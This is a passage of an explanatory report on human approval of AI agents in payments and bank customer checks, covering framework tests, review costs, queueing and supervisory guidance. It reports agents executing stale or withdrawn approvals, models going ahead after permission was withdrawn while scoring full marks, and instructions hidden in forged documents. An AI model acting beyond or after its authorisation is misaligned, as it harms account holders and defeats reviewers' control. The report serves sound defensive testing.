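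The PSR adds a refund for consumers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank or payment provider. The refund would probably not apply if a fake ticket page misled an agent, since the fraudster was not pretending to be the bank. EU consumers usually have 14 days to return goods they buy online, but that right does not cover tickets for an event on a specific date.

Card companies may fill part of the gap by contract. American Express has said it will in future protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error, if the agent is registered and sent the company the customer's authenticated instructions. Claims may fail when the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" product. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) adds that the company's system for recording instructions had no live integrations in October.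 Even once the protection is in place, a customer with the wrong concert tickets might not benefit, because the authenticated instruction said 13 December.

### When a company's agent pays

Companies have more to lose when one agent can handle too many steps of a payment. If the insurer's agent could add a supplier, approve that supplier's invoice and release the money, one forged document could be enough to get a fraudulent payment made. PYMNTS describes an emerging rule that nobody should be able to request, approve and execute the same payment. This rule extends maker-checker to the release of the money.

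For the $240,000 invoice, the agent can only request the payment. A finance manager uses a separate application to sign an approval for that exact amount, supplier and account number. The payment software, which already compares the final instruction with the approved version, marks the approval as used once it releases the money. The approval should be stored in the payment software rather than with the agent, because an approval can also become outdated inside the agent's own software.

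The company has to separate the powers in practice as well as on paper. Two agents that share a login are effectively one agent. An administrator who can create approvers and edit suppliers could also bypass the separation alone, so the insurer should require a second person to approve changes to the approver or supplier list.

Exact approval makes less sense for very small purchases. Suppose an agent buys 3,000 pieces of market data a month at 4 cents each. At ten seconds per approval, an employee would spend more than eight hours a month reviewing $120 of purchases. Mastercard designed Agent Pay for Machines, introduced in June 2026, for purchases of this kind. A business sets the permitted purchases and spending limits, and the system enforces them when the agent pays, according to The Paypers. In a Singapore pilot, an agent used it to buy digital services.

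## Software tests: does the agent do what the reviewer decided?

A signed approval records what a person decided, but the agent's software still has to carry it out. It must block a payment the reviewer rejects and should send one the reviewer approves. Several research groups tested this in 2026 and found failures that a reviewer would probably miss, because the screen still shows the decision as recorded. Deng, Lu and colleagues published the broadest of these tests in November 2026, in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*.

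### Two requirements

Deng and colleagues call their first requirement refusal safety. No rejected action may happen after the decision, even if the system later reverses it. The second, bounded authorization completeness, is that every approved action happens within a set number of conversation turns, as long as it is still possible and its conditions still hold. The work an agent still owes at any moment is

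pending = actions approved in the latest decision − actions completed

If a reviewer approves two transfers and then withdraws one, only the other is pending.

The researchers ran two baselines, an agent that never acts and one that ignores its reviewer. The first carried out no rejected actions but also completed none of the 100 approved tasks. The second completed all 100 approved tasks but also carried out all 100 rejected actions. Each baseline met one requirement perfectly and failed the other, so a supplier that reports only one of the two figures gives very little evidence that its agent follows the reviewer's decisions.

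A bank can lose money when an approved action never runs. If a reviewer approves cancelling a duplicate $240,000 payment and the cancellation never runs, the duplicate goes out while everyone believes it was cancelled.

### How the researchers checked

A reviewer's decision can fail to take effect at three levels. The model has to choose the right action. The agent software, usually a ready-made framework, has to pause that action, store it and resume it. The workflow, or the steps around the agent, has to send approvals and rejections down different paths.

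Most of the tests took place in a simulated online shop from τ-bench, a public set of customer-service tasks such as cancelling orders and changing addresses. After each run, the researchers checked the shop's records rather than the agent's closing message to see what had changed. If an approved action was missing, they carried it out on a copy of the records to confirm that the agent could have done it.

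### What the models did

The researchers prepared 100 situations and ran each one twice per model, once with an approval and once with a rejection.

| Model | Approved work completed | Rejected action ran |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Total | 293 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

Even with no failures in 100 runs, each model's true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7%. A smaller test added pressure, such as an urgent shipping deadline or an earlier consent that no longer applied. The models still completed all 72 approved actions, and none of the 72 rejected actions ran.

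In most of the seven unfinished cases, the agent asked again about something the customer had already approved. In one case, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled one order and then asked the customer to approve the other again. In another, it confused the address on a customer's profile with the address on an order. But one of its repeated questions was reasonable, because an exchange turned out to have a price difference. A bank would want its agent to stop there too, so it is sometimes correct for an agent to leave an approved action unfinished.

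In a further 3,300 runs with approvals only, the models completed 3,232. One version of the prompt gave the model a running list of what the customer had approved and what was already done. Each of the three models completed all 150 of its runs with that list. GPT-6.1-Sol had completed 142 of 150 on the same 30 tasks with the original prompt, a difference that could be chance. The list is still worth including because it is easy to add.

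### Approvals that the software lost

The frameworks lost far more approvals than the models did. In CrewAI, a widely used framework, an agent can work on several branches of a task in parallel and pause one of them for approval. When the reviewer approved, version 1.15.37 stored the decision and left the business records intact, but it sometimes failed to put the branch back in its queue. As a result, 336 of 672 approved actions did not run. After the researchers repaired the code that resumes paused branches, all 672 ran. The software also blocked all 672 rejected actions.

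The rate of exactly 50% suggests that the fault appears every time in some arrangements and never in others. A bank with one of the bad arrangements would probably lose every approval that passed through it. The 672 runs also reuse 42 proposals from 20 customers, so the 50% does not estimate how often this happens to users.

Google's Agent Development Kit lost approvals in a different way. The researchers gave it three tasks, each with two orders to cancel. When the customer approved both cancellations in one reply, only one ran, in all three tasks and with all three models. Both ran when the approvals arrived separately. Google's documentation labels the kit's confirmation feature experimental and says that each reply should carry the identifier of the request it answers. A principal who approves ten rebalancing orders in one batch should check that all ten reach the exchange.

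Two other frameworks, LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, lost no approved actions in comparable replays, so the problem is avoidable.

### Rejections that came too late or went nowhere

For the third level, Deng and colleagues used n8n, a tool for linking applications into automated workflows, whose users publish templates. They selected 100 templates with an approval step and replayed them while intercepting the outside services. They then removed templates that did not run to the end or had no comparable rejection, which left 59. The rejection stopped the action in all but four of these.

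Three of the four workflows acted the same way whether the reviewer clicked yes or no. One sent a customer reply, one ordered a video and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection path, but that path wrote "Approved" into the status field. Changing that word fixed it. All four would pass an inspection that only checked whether the workflow contained an approval step.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested five framework versions that pause for approval before acting, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, and found a fault that looks more serious. In all five, the pause stopped only its own branch. Another action in the same step went ahead while the reviewer was still deciding, so a rejection came too late to stop it. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models, and in none of the 1,200 runs where every action had to pass a separate gate outside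 the framework.

These results seem to conflict with Deng and colleagues' clean replays of the same two frameworks, most likely because the approvals were placed differently. Khan put the approval on one branch and the consequential action on a parallel branch, where nothing paused it, whereas Deng and colleagues seem to have attached approvals directly to the actions. In Khan's 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions in the same step as the approval went ahead during the pause, while none of the 363 placed after it did. A developer can therefore avoid the fault by giving each payment its own approval and placing the payment after it.

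Khan chose the tasks for the 1,200 runs because they trigger the fault. On ordinary τ-bench tasks, the models mostly made one change at a time, so the fault could rarely occur. That gives a bank little assurance, because a new model may work differently.

The software can also misinterpret the reviewer's decision. CrewAI's *Human Feedback in Flows* explains that a language model converts the reviewer's typed comment into an outcome such as "approved" or "rejected". The model could easily convert "Fine, but not until Friday" into an approval. Developers can also set the outcome for a reviewer who presses Enter without typing. The documentation recommends defaulting to a request for revision, but one of its code samples uses "approved". For payments, it would be safer to provide separate approve and reject buttons and treat no response as a rejection.

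### A transfer that should have stopped

The banking tests used Agno, another framework, and dealt with approvals that go out of date. A reviewer approved a transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account. Before the agent resumed, another authorised payment settled. These invented figures show the problem:

| Event | Balance |
|---|---|
| The reviewer approves a $150,000 transfer if at least $300,000 remains afterwards | $500,000 |
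| Another authorised payment of $120,000 settles | $380,000 |
| The agent resumes and makes the transfer | $230,000 |

The approval was sensible when the reviewer gave it, since the transfer would have left $350,000. By the time the transfer ran, it broke the reviewer's condition. Nothing checked the condition again after the pause, and in the tests the transfer ran in all four approved cases with each of the three models.

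In two of the GPT-6.1-Sol cases, the model's service failed after the money had moved, so an error message at the end of a run doesn't mean the transfer failed.

In a second banking test, the reviewer withdrew an approved transfer and approved a different one by typing a new instruction. The old transfer ran in all four cases, again with each model, because the software acted on the stored approval before it read the new text. Reviewers need to be able to cancel the stored approval, because telling the agent about the change is not enough. In a third test, the agent handed its remaining work to a specialist agent, and some approved work went missing in seven of 16 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5, one with DeepSeek and none with GPT-6.1-Sol. The set-ups differed too much to rank the models.

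Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found the same weakness in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. The owner of a support ticket changed a relevant fact while an action was waiting for approval. LangChain then carried out all 28 actions it should have refused, while a version with a final check refused them all.

Telling the agent about a change helps, but only if the notice arrives in time. In Santos-Grueiro's tests of other services, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without valid authority in 25 of 36 runs when it was not told of a change, and in 1 of 36 when it was. In the LangChain cases, the model could not react because the change came after its last step. The payment system therefore has to check that the authority is still valid.

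### What to recheck at the moment of payment

Santos-Grueiro lists five things that must hold when an action takes effect. For the $150,000 transfer, they would be:

| Check | Question for the transfer |
|---|---|
| Live approval | Has the reviewer withdrawn it, or has it expired? |
| Current facts | Will $300,000 still remain, and is the payee still in good standing? |
| Exact action | Are the amount and account the ones the reviewer approved? |
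| Earlier steps | Has the sanctions check finished? |
| Permitted route | Is this task still running, or has somebody cancelled it? |

All five answers must belong to the same approval. Suppose the reviewer approves the transfer under an old contract, approves it again under a new one, and then withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still live and the second matches the current contract, so software that checked these two conditions separately could find both met, even though no live approval covers a payment under the new contract.

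The reserve condition also has to be in a form that software can evaluate. If the form has a field for the minimum balance, the payment system can subtract the payment and check that $300,000 remains, which it can't do from a note in a comment box. Checking at the last moment need not delay a payment much. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, it typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds to check the approval and make the change.

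The software must check and pay in a single operation. Suppose an account holds $380,000 and two transfers of $50,000 arrive together. Each would pass the check, because on its own it would leave $330,000. If the software checks both before paying either, both go through and the balance falls to $280,000. In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng and Wu (2026) sent 256 transfers at once against a budget with room for 50. About 80 went through when the software checked first and paid afterwards, compared with exactly 50 when it combined the two steps.

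With rechecking, a reviewer may approve a transfer only to see it refused. In another test by Peng and Wu, a competing transfer always went first, and rechecking cancelled every waiting approval. Setting the money aside while the reviewer decided prevented all of those cancellations. In the example, the bank would hold $150,000 from the start and refuse the $120,000 payment, which would be a bad outcome if that payment was the payroll. The bank has to decide which payments take priority, and holds should expire so that a forgotten approval doesn't tie up money for a week.

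An approved action can also have consequences that nobody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an invoice as paid, which makes the database send a notification. The paper's software compares all the resulting changes with the approved ones before making them final. It accepted all 618 correct runs and blocked every faulty result tested. Without the rule that each approval works only once, repeating an old approval caused a second action in 20 of 20 attempts. This method suits a bank's own database, but a payment that has reached another bank is already final, and the software can only raise an alert and stop the next step.

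In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) propose a similar final check of the reviewed item, the policy version and the steps taken. They tested it by reconstructing 271,035 past records, which provides weaker evidence about live systems than the other experiments do.

### How much this says about banks

None of these researchers tested a bank's live system. Deng and colleagues picked their 100 shop situations because they looked risky, so the result of 293 out of 300 can't be used to forecast ordinary work. The reserve result comes from four cases per model, and the researchers had to adapt the set-up for two of the three models. The n8n templates are public examples, which a bank would presumably review before using. A bank's payment system may also have its own balance checks that would have stopped the transfer.

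However, banks build agents with the same frameworks, and the faults occur in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security notices about approval faults that the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code had fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval had not covered, and in five, an approval stayed valid after a change that should have ended it. Thirteen of the 17 concerned OpenClaw, so the notices do not show how common such faults are in other products.

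Ordinary performance scores are unlikely to reveal that an agent acted after permission was withdrawn. In several τ-bench tasks, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the customer's permission just before the agent acted. Four models went ahead in all 12 runs, and the benchmark's official scorer gave every run full marks because the database ended up as the task required.

### An acceptance test

A bank can test its approval step in a few days with a copy of its system and a simulated bank connection. The tester should count payments at the simulated bank, since the agent's own log may be wrong.

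| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Approve one payment and reject an identical one | One payment |
| Approve two payments in a single reply | Both run, once each |
| Put two payments in the same step, wait ten minutes, then approve one and reject the other | Nothing runs during the wait, then only the approved payment |
| Restart the software while a payment is waiting, then approve it | The payment runs once |
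| Approve a transfer with a minimum balance, then spend part of the balance | The transfer stops and returns to the reviewer |
| Approve two transfers that fit the limit separately but not together | Only one runs |
| Withdraw an approved transfer and approve another | Only the new one runs |
| Hand one approved and one rejected payment to a second agent | Only the approved one runs |
| Leave a request unanswered, and answer another with "Fine, but not until Friday" | Neither runs |
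| Cut the connection just after the bank accepts a payment | The software asks the bank what happened before trying again |

The framework faults that Deng and colleagues found tended to recur whenever the arrangement was the same. A few repeats of each test should therefore be enough to find such faults, but the bank has to test every arrangement it uses. Model mistakes are occasional, so finding them takes more runs. If a model leaves 2% of approvals unfinished, the bank needs about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one unfinished approval.

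The agent should not launch if a rejected payment runs during testing. An approved payment that doesn't go through is less alarming if someone finds out quickly, so the live system should alert staff when an approved payment has not reached the bank within, say, 15 minutes. Staff should then check with the bank before paying by hand, or they may pay twice. The bank should repeat the whole test whenever the model, the framework or the workflow changes, even if only one word in a status field changes.

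## Customer checks: the cost of reviewing more cases

Even if its software carries out every decision correctly, a firm must still choose how many cases its reviewers should see. Banks face this choice daily when they check customers. Before opening an account or granting credit, a bank runs a know-your-customer (KYC) check to confirm who the applicant is and look for signs of financial crime. Afterwards it monitors the customer's transactions, and investigators look into alerts about unusual ones. Sending more of this work to people may catch more criminals, but it takes more staff time and makes honest customers wait.

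### A lender that sends one case in five to people

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that run KYC checks for a US consumer credit product. Before using the agents, the lender handled about 100 cases a day with both automated rules and manual work, and the median case took two to three days.

One agent now coordinates four others. The first verifies identity documents, and the second retrieves the applicant's credit bureau data. The third works out whether the lender's policy on bank transfers applies, and the fourth decides whether the applicant needs extra verification. The coordinating agent combines their results into a recommendation to pass, refer or reject the applicant, with reasons.

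About four in five cases are finished the same day without a reviewer. The rest go to reviewers, who finish them within a week. Some are referred because of a privacy measure. The model never receives the applicant's documents, because other software first extracts the fields the check needs and removes or encodes personal details. If a case depends on anything outside those fields, the agents can't settle it. Extracting more fields would let them finish more cases, but it would also send more data to the model and create more places where instructions could be hidden in a forged document.

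If every referred case took the full seven days, these cases would add 1.4 days to the average wait, so applicants as a whole probably gained. The fifth whose cases were referred may not have gained, because a week is longer than the old median wait, although difficult cases may always have taken longer than the median.

The four-in-five figure also leaves out people who never entered the process. The product required two ways to contact each applicant, and roughly one applicant in nine had only one, typically after losing access to an old email address. The lender considered a separate route for them but decided it would cost too much. If 900 people applied, the lender would turn away about 100 at the start, 160 would wait for a reviewer, and 640, or 71% of all applicants, would finish the same day.

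Guda and colleagues are reporting on their own system, and the records behind their figures are confidential. They give no error rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agents accept more false identities than the staff did. They also do not report how often reviewers changed a recommendation, which makes it hard to judge whether one case in five is too many or too few.

### How the lender's records changed

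Reviewers used to work in several systems and write free-text notes, so the lender could reconstruct the reasons for some decisions but not others. The agents produced structured results, but at first their tool calls went into a log with no link to the case, so an auditor who started from a refused application could not reliably find the documents and policies behind the refusal.

The lender then required every tool call to carry the case number, which let its auditors rebuild the full chain of calls from that number alone. This was expensive because the team had to change and retest every existing tool. A firm that is still building its tools can avoid this expense by including the case number from the start.

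The most serious failure involved an out-of-date policy. The compliance team had dropped extra verification for applicants above a certain credit score. The new document reached the system automatically, but a person had to approve it before the agents could use it. Until then, the agents kept demanding extra verification from people who no longer needed it. Internal audit found the problem, and the system's own monitoring did not. (Elsewhere in the paper, the authors describe the approval step as a remedy for this failure, so the order of events is unclear.)

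Guda and colleagues propose that the system send affected cases to people while a new policy is waiting for approval. This would prevent the repeated error, but it could send reviewers a large share of the day's applicants at once.

### What other banks have published

Bank of Singapore, the private-banking arm of OCBC, uses an agent platform to gather and check information on wealthy customers. Staff still review the cases and make the decisions. According to OCBC (2026), the bank can now open an account in 15 business days, compared with an industry median of about six weeks. OCBC's head of compliance described the 15 days as a target for the median and said simple cases might take a day. Reuters reported that only about 50 clients had completed the process by late July, so the evidence is thin.

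An earlier tool at the same bank cut the time to write a report on the source of a customer's wealth from 10 days to one hour, according to Bank of Singapore (2025). Opening an account still takes weeks, so most of that time must go to other work, probably obtaining documents and reviewing the case. A faster agent would do little to speed up either task.

The British bank Starling has gone further, with an agent that investigates a money-laundering alert, writes the audit trail and reaches a decision within 17 seconds. The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026) notes that the bank has not disclosed how far people review these decisions, how many alerts there are or how many are false alarms. Starling has good reason to want checks that can grow with its business. The FCA fined it almost £29 million after its controls failed to keep pace with growth from about 43,000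 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. But the agent's speed is easier to measure than its accuracy, because customer complaints won't reveal when it has wrongly closed an alert about a money launderer.

JPMorgan intended to cut a process from up to five days to less than a minute, according to *Banks eye agentic AI to streamline KYC workflows*. At Incore Bank in Switzerland, a trial system extracted data from customers' documents with up to 99% accuracy, The Paypers reported. If that means 99% of fields are correct and a customer's file has 40 fields, about a third of files would contain at least one error.

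### What human oversight costs

Pan says in The Business Times that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of a banking customer-service agent's variable running costs. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) is the source of that estimate, but does not describe a sample or a method. The estimate excludes fixed costs, such as computing infrastructure and the specialists who maintain the agent. For customer onboarding, McKinsey says only that it would expect experts to review 10 to 20% of runs. The lender's rate of one in five is at the top of that range.

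McKinsey repeated the 70 to 75% figure in an October 2026 report on financial crime, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*. This appears to be the same customer-service estimate, so it does not confirm that KYC checks have the same cost structure.

Oversight can also make up a high percentage of the cost without being expensive in absolute terms. The human share rises whenever computing gets cheaper, even if reviewers cost the same as before. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people oversee the agents, and the total cost still falls from $50–150 per customer to $10–30.

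The estimate is more useful for showing where a firm could save money. If oversight makes up 72% of variable costs and the model's charges make up 23%, halving the number of reviews cuts variable costs by 36%, while halving the model's charges cuts them by 11.5%. This explains why firms want fewer reviews, but they save money overall only if the reviews they drop would not have prevented losses larger than the saving.

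### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself on average when

p × L × c > R + D

where p is the probability that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the share of errors that the reviewer catches. R is the cost of the review, and D is the cost of the delay. The figures in this example are invented:

| | $50,000 transfer | $500 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an error | 0.2% | 1% |
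| Loss from an error | $50,000 | $500 |
| Share of errors caught | 60% | 60% |
| Expected saving | $60 | $3 |
| Review cost, at $60 an hour | $10 for 10 minutes | $5 for 5 minutes |
| Delay cost | $5 | $1 |
| Is the review worth it? | Yes, $60 exceeds $15 | No, $3 is less than $6 |

The refund is five times as likely to be wrong, but too little money is at stake to justify checking it. It would be worth checking if the probability of an error rose above 2%. A refund to a bank account that the customer changed an hour ago might well be that risky, so a firm should escalate cases based on warning signs as well as value.

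The agent's inconsistency is one such sign. In the evaluations The Tribune describes, agents gave the same answer to the same input 72 to 100% of the time. A bank could run each case twice and have a person review those where the answers differ. At 72% consistency, a person would review 28% of cases, and the bank would still miss any mistake the agent makes both times. CafeF's *McKinsey*, a Vietnamese article on the same report, adds that agents do worse when a check requires judgment, such as whether a news story about a crime refers to the right person. Those cases should also have a higher p.

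Reviewing even the large transfer can lose money if reviewers catch too few errors. If they catch only 5%, which is plausible if they mostly accept the agent's recommendation, the expected saving drops from $60 to $5, less than the $15 the review costs. The firm should improve the review screen before sending reviewers more cases.

The loss should also exclude whatever the firm can recover. If a known supplier would return 80% of a mistaken $50,000 transfer, the loss is $10,000 and the review saves $12 on average, slightly less than it costs.

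L is harder to estimate in customer checks, because much of the harm from accepting a money launderer falls on other people, and a fine may come years later. A firm may also accept a review that loses money on average to avoid a rare loss that could ruin it. The calculation doesn't apply if the law requires a person to decide.

### Why a small increase in reviews can cause a long wait

The delay cost depends on how many other cases are waiting. Suppose a team can complete 120 reviews an hour. The simplest standard model of a queue, called M/M/1, treats the team as a single reviewer who takes cases in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random times, review times vary randomly around their average (following an exponential distribution), and both rates stay the same long enough for the queue to settle. The average time from a case's arrival to the decision is then

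1 / (reviews per hour − arrivals per hour)

| Arrivals per hour | Average time to a decision | Average number of unfinished cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 minutes | 5 |
| 110 | 6 minutes | 11 |
| 118 | 30 minutes | 59 |
| 119 | 60 minutes | 119 |
| 120 or more | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Arrivals rise by 18% between the first row and the third, but the average time becomes ten times as long. This happens because a team can't use quiet periods to review cases that haven't arrived yet. A team with room for 20 extra cases an hour soon clears a burst of arrivals, while a team with room for only two can have a backlog for hours.

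A single reviewer who finishes 120 cases an hour spends 30 seconds on each, which is too short for a proper review. Ten reviewers who take five minutes per case have the same total capacity, and waits grow in a similar way. The average wait before a review starts rises from about 1.5 minutes at 100 arrivals an hour to about 28 minutes at 118.

If an agent handles 1,000 cases an hour, sending 100 of them for approval means 10% coverage, and sending 118 means 11.8%. A manager who tightens a rule slightly could therefore make the delay ten times longer without expecting to. At 13% coverage, the backlog would grow by about 80 cases in an eight-hour day.

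Extra reviews also delay cases that were going to a reviewer anyway. At 100 arrivals an hour, there are five unfinished cases on average, so customers together wait five hours for every hour that passes. At 118 arrivals an hour, they wait 59 hours, so the 18 extra reviews add 54 hours of waiting, or an average of three hours each. If an hour's wait costs $5, each extra review causes $15 of delay, but a firm that counted only the new case's own half hour would put the cost at $2.50.

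Conversely, if the team could complete 130 reviews an hour, the average time at 118 arrivals an hour would fall from 30 minutes to five. Hiring one more person may therefore be a better way to shorten a long queue than removing a useful check.

Guda and colleagues include a formula for average waiting time, but they treat the one-week review time as fixed and acknowledge that this ignores queueing. If the lender's applications doubled and its review team stayed the same size, reviews would probably take longer than a week.

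### Backlogs at Block and Coinbase

NYDFS (2025), New York's financial regulator, found serious weaknesses in how Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, checked customers and monitored transactions. Block's backlog of alerts grew from 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020, partly because it had not predicted how new customers would affect alert numbers, according to BankersOnline. Block filed some reports of suspicious activity more than a year after the alert.

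That growth averages only about 200 alerts a day over two years. In PYMNTS's *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock*, Madhu Nadig of Flagright, which sells AI agents for this work, says a typical investigation takes about five minutes. At that rate, roughly three more full-time investigators could have kept the backlog from growing. Many of Block's alerts may have taken much longer, but the staffing shortfall was probably small compared with the backlog it created.

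Clearing a backlog in a hurry can lower the quality of reviews. By the end of 2021, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, and over 14,000 customers were waiting for deeper checks, according to NYDFS's *Coinbase Consent Order* (2023). Coinbase hired more than 1,000 contractors to work through the alerts. The law firm BakerHostetler reports that when an audit firm examined about 73,000 alerts that three contractors had cleared, more than half failed its quality check. For one contractor, 96% of the sampled alerts failed.

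In terms of the formula, Coinbase incurred R tens of thousands of times for reviews with a very low c. Agents could ease the workload, and Nadig says they can cut an investigation from five minutes to perhaps one. That is a seller's estimate, and accuracy may suffer if the investigator reads only the agent's summary.

### Small errors that never reach a threshold

A rule that sends every payment above a certain value to a reviewer works when large payments carry most of the risk, but it fails if an agent makes the same small error many times. Suppose an agent issues 400 refunds a day, averaging $60, and the firm reviews refunds above $500. If a fault adds $40 to every refund, the firm loses $16,000 a day without a reviewer seeing any of the refunds.

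A cumulative limit, like the fund manager's daily one, would catch this. Normal refunds total $24,000 a day. With a daily limit of $30,000, the software would stop the faulty agent after 300 refunds of $100. The firm would have overpaid $12,000 by then, but the loss could not grow overnight.

Cumulative limits also catch split payments, as with the insurer's invoices. KPMG warns that automation can divide an activity into thousands of small steps and strain thresholds designed for human behaviour. However, the limit has to cover all of a person's accounts. Cash App let people make transactions up to a certain amount from "restricted" accounts without a full identity check, and Willkie (2025) explains that bad actors got around this by opening several accounts. A firm should therefore add up payments by customer, destination and agent, and link accounts that share a device or a bank account.

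If a daily limit resets at midnight, an agent can use the whole limit at 23:55 and again at 00:05. A limit on the total paid over the previous 24 hours, recalculated before each payment, prevents this.

Even a good cumulative limit misses errors that are small compared with ordinary variation. If the fault adds $5 to each refund instead of $40, the daily total is $26,000 and stays under the limit, while the firm loses $2,000 a day.

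### Random samples

The firm can find the $5 fault by checking a random sample of refunds after paying them. Since every refund is wrong, comparing one with the original order would be enough. A fault that affects only 5% of refunds takes longer to find. If reviewers check 20 of the day's 400 refunds, the sample has about a 65% chance of including a faulty one on the first day and 96% within three days. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the faulty refunds they see, their chances of finding one are about 46% and 84%.

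Checking 20 refunds takes 100 minutes a day, compared with more than 33 hours for all 400, and no customer waits. These checks can be worthwhile even though a $500 refund was not worth reviewing under the review formula. The formula counts only the loss on that one refund, whereas a sampled check can expose a fault that affects every later refund. Finding the $5 fault a week earlier saves $14,000, enough to pay for 2,800 checks at $5 each.

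Software should choose the sample from the payment system's records, not the agent's log, and the reviewer also needs a source independent of the agent. With the out-of-date KYC policy, a reviewer would have spotted the error in the first affected case by checking the agent's work against the compliance team's current version, but would have found nothing wrong using the agent's copy.

Sampling is a poor defence against rare, large losses. A 5% sample of payments will miss a major fraud 95% of the time, and will catch the rest only after the money has gone. Large payments still need approval in advance. The Tribune reports that McKinsey lists checking samples instead of every output among the measures that could together cut an agent's costs by more than half, but advises caution in regulated work.

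### Planted errors

Samples show how often the agent is wrong. A firm can learn how often reviewers notice mistakes by planting errors in their queue, as the lender might do with its loan officers. This gives an estimate of c, the number in the formula that firms are least likely to know.

Suppose the firm plants 40 errors among ordinary transfers and reviewers catch 24. The estimated catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error from about 45% to 75%. For the $50,000 transfer, the expected saving is between $45 and $75, well above the $15 cost. For the $500 refund, it is between about $2 and $4, still below the $6 cost. Forty tests are therefore enough to make both decisions, even though they don't measure the catch rate very precisely.

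The planted errors must resemble the ones the firm worries about, since a reviewer who spots a wrong amount may still accept a forged passport. They should also change often enough that reviewers don't learn to recognise them. A useful test for KYC staff would be a case the agent handled under a rule the bank replaced last week. The payment system must block every planted case even if the reviewer approves it, and the firm should label these cases in its log so that they don't distort later counts.

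Tests also take up reviewers' time. In a queue with 118 arrivals an hour and capacity for 120, one planted test case an hour would double the average time to a decision, from 30 minutes to an hour. The firm should test reviewers when they are busy, because they are most likely to rush then, but it needs to add capacity for the tests first.

### When the delay does the harm

Holding a payment can prevent fraud, but it can also leave an honest customer unable to pay rent or staff. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 5611426*, a customer complained that Starling had delayed releasing money from abroad that other regulated banks had already checked. An investigator proposed a settlement. Starling accepted it but the customer's representative did not, and the ombudsman reached the same conclusion as the investigator.

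A second bank may have good reasons to check again, since it knows things about its customer that the first does not. But the customer bears most of the cost of the wait, so a bank can easily leave it out of the calculation. Suppose a bank is deciding whether to hold a $2,000 transfer for review. The review costs $5 and catches 60% of frauds, and the hold costs an honest customer $100 in late fees and trouble. Only honest customers suffer that cost, so the hold is worthwhile if

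p × $2,000 × 0.6 > $5 + (1 − p) × $100

This is true when the probability of fraud is above about 8%. A bank that ignored the $100 would hold any transfer with a fraud probability above 0.4%. At that threshold, it would stop about 240 honest customers for each fraudster, compared with about 11 at the 8% threshold.

Slow checks can also drive customers away. Family Wealth Report's *Bank of Singapore Deploys AI To Accelerate Source Of Wealth Verification* (2025) puts the average share of applicants who abandon account opening at around 10%. Not all of them leave because of the wait, but the bank's error count will rarely include those who do.

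Banks can reduce the harm without dropping the check. They can review holds in order of urgency, so that a house purchase due today comes before a transfer between a customer's own savings accounts. An agent could also ask the customer for the missing document immediately, without anyone's approval, instead of waiting three days for a reviewer to open the file.

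## Supervisors in 2026: when approval is expected

In 2026, the FSB and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, each published a text on overseeing AI, including agents. Neither text sets an amount above which a person must approve a payment, so each firm has to choose its own and may have to defend that choice to an examiner.

### The FSB's menu of oversight

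The FSB's June 2026 draft describes six common forms of human oversight. Firms choose among them according to the risk, the law and what is technically possible.

| Form | What people do | Example in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision the AI makes | Approving a health insurance claim |
| Human on the loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | Taking over from a chatbot when a customer is frustrated |
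| AI in the loop | Stay in control while other AI helps them monitor | Responding to automated alerts |
| Human in command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits | Overseeing highly autonomous agents |
| Kill switch | Stop the AI or take work back from it in stages | Disabling a trading algorithm |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against a result | Reconsidering a refused loan |

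The FSB and the OCC use "human in the loop" differently. In the FSB's draft, a human in the loop approves all of the AI's decisions, while an agent that asks for help only when it is unsure has a human on the loop. The OCC applies "in the loop" to review and approval before an action goes ahead, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The insurer's agent waits for approval on 40 invoices a month and pays the other 960 itself. Those 40 payments have a human in the loop by the OCC's definition, but the arrangement as a whole probably doesn't by the FSB's. A firm that promises "a human in the loop" should therefore say which actions wait for a person and what share of all actions they make up.

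The draft is more specific about agents that move money, especially customers' money. It suggests approval by a person, or dual authorisation, for transactions above a certain value. Firms can also deny the agent access to the payment system, so that a person has to send each payment. This is stricter than requiring approval only for large payments, since the insurer's 960 smaller invoices would no longer be paid automatically.

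Dual authorisation means that two people must approve. Whether the second is worth paying for depends mostly on what they look at. Suppose the $240,000 invoice has a 0.2% chance of being wrong, the first reviewer catches 60% of errors, and each review costs $15 including the delay. The expected loss that remains after the first review is

0.002 × 0.4 × $240,000 = $192

A second reviewer who phones the supplier and catches 60% of the remaining errors saves about $115. One who reads the same screen as the first reviewer and catches only 5% of those errors saves less than $10, which is less than the review costs.

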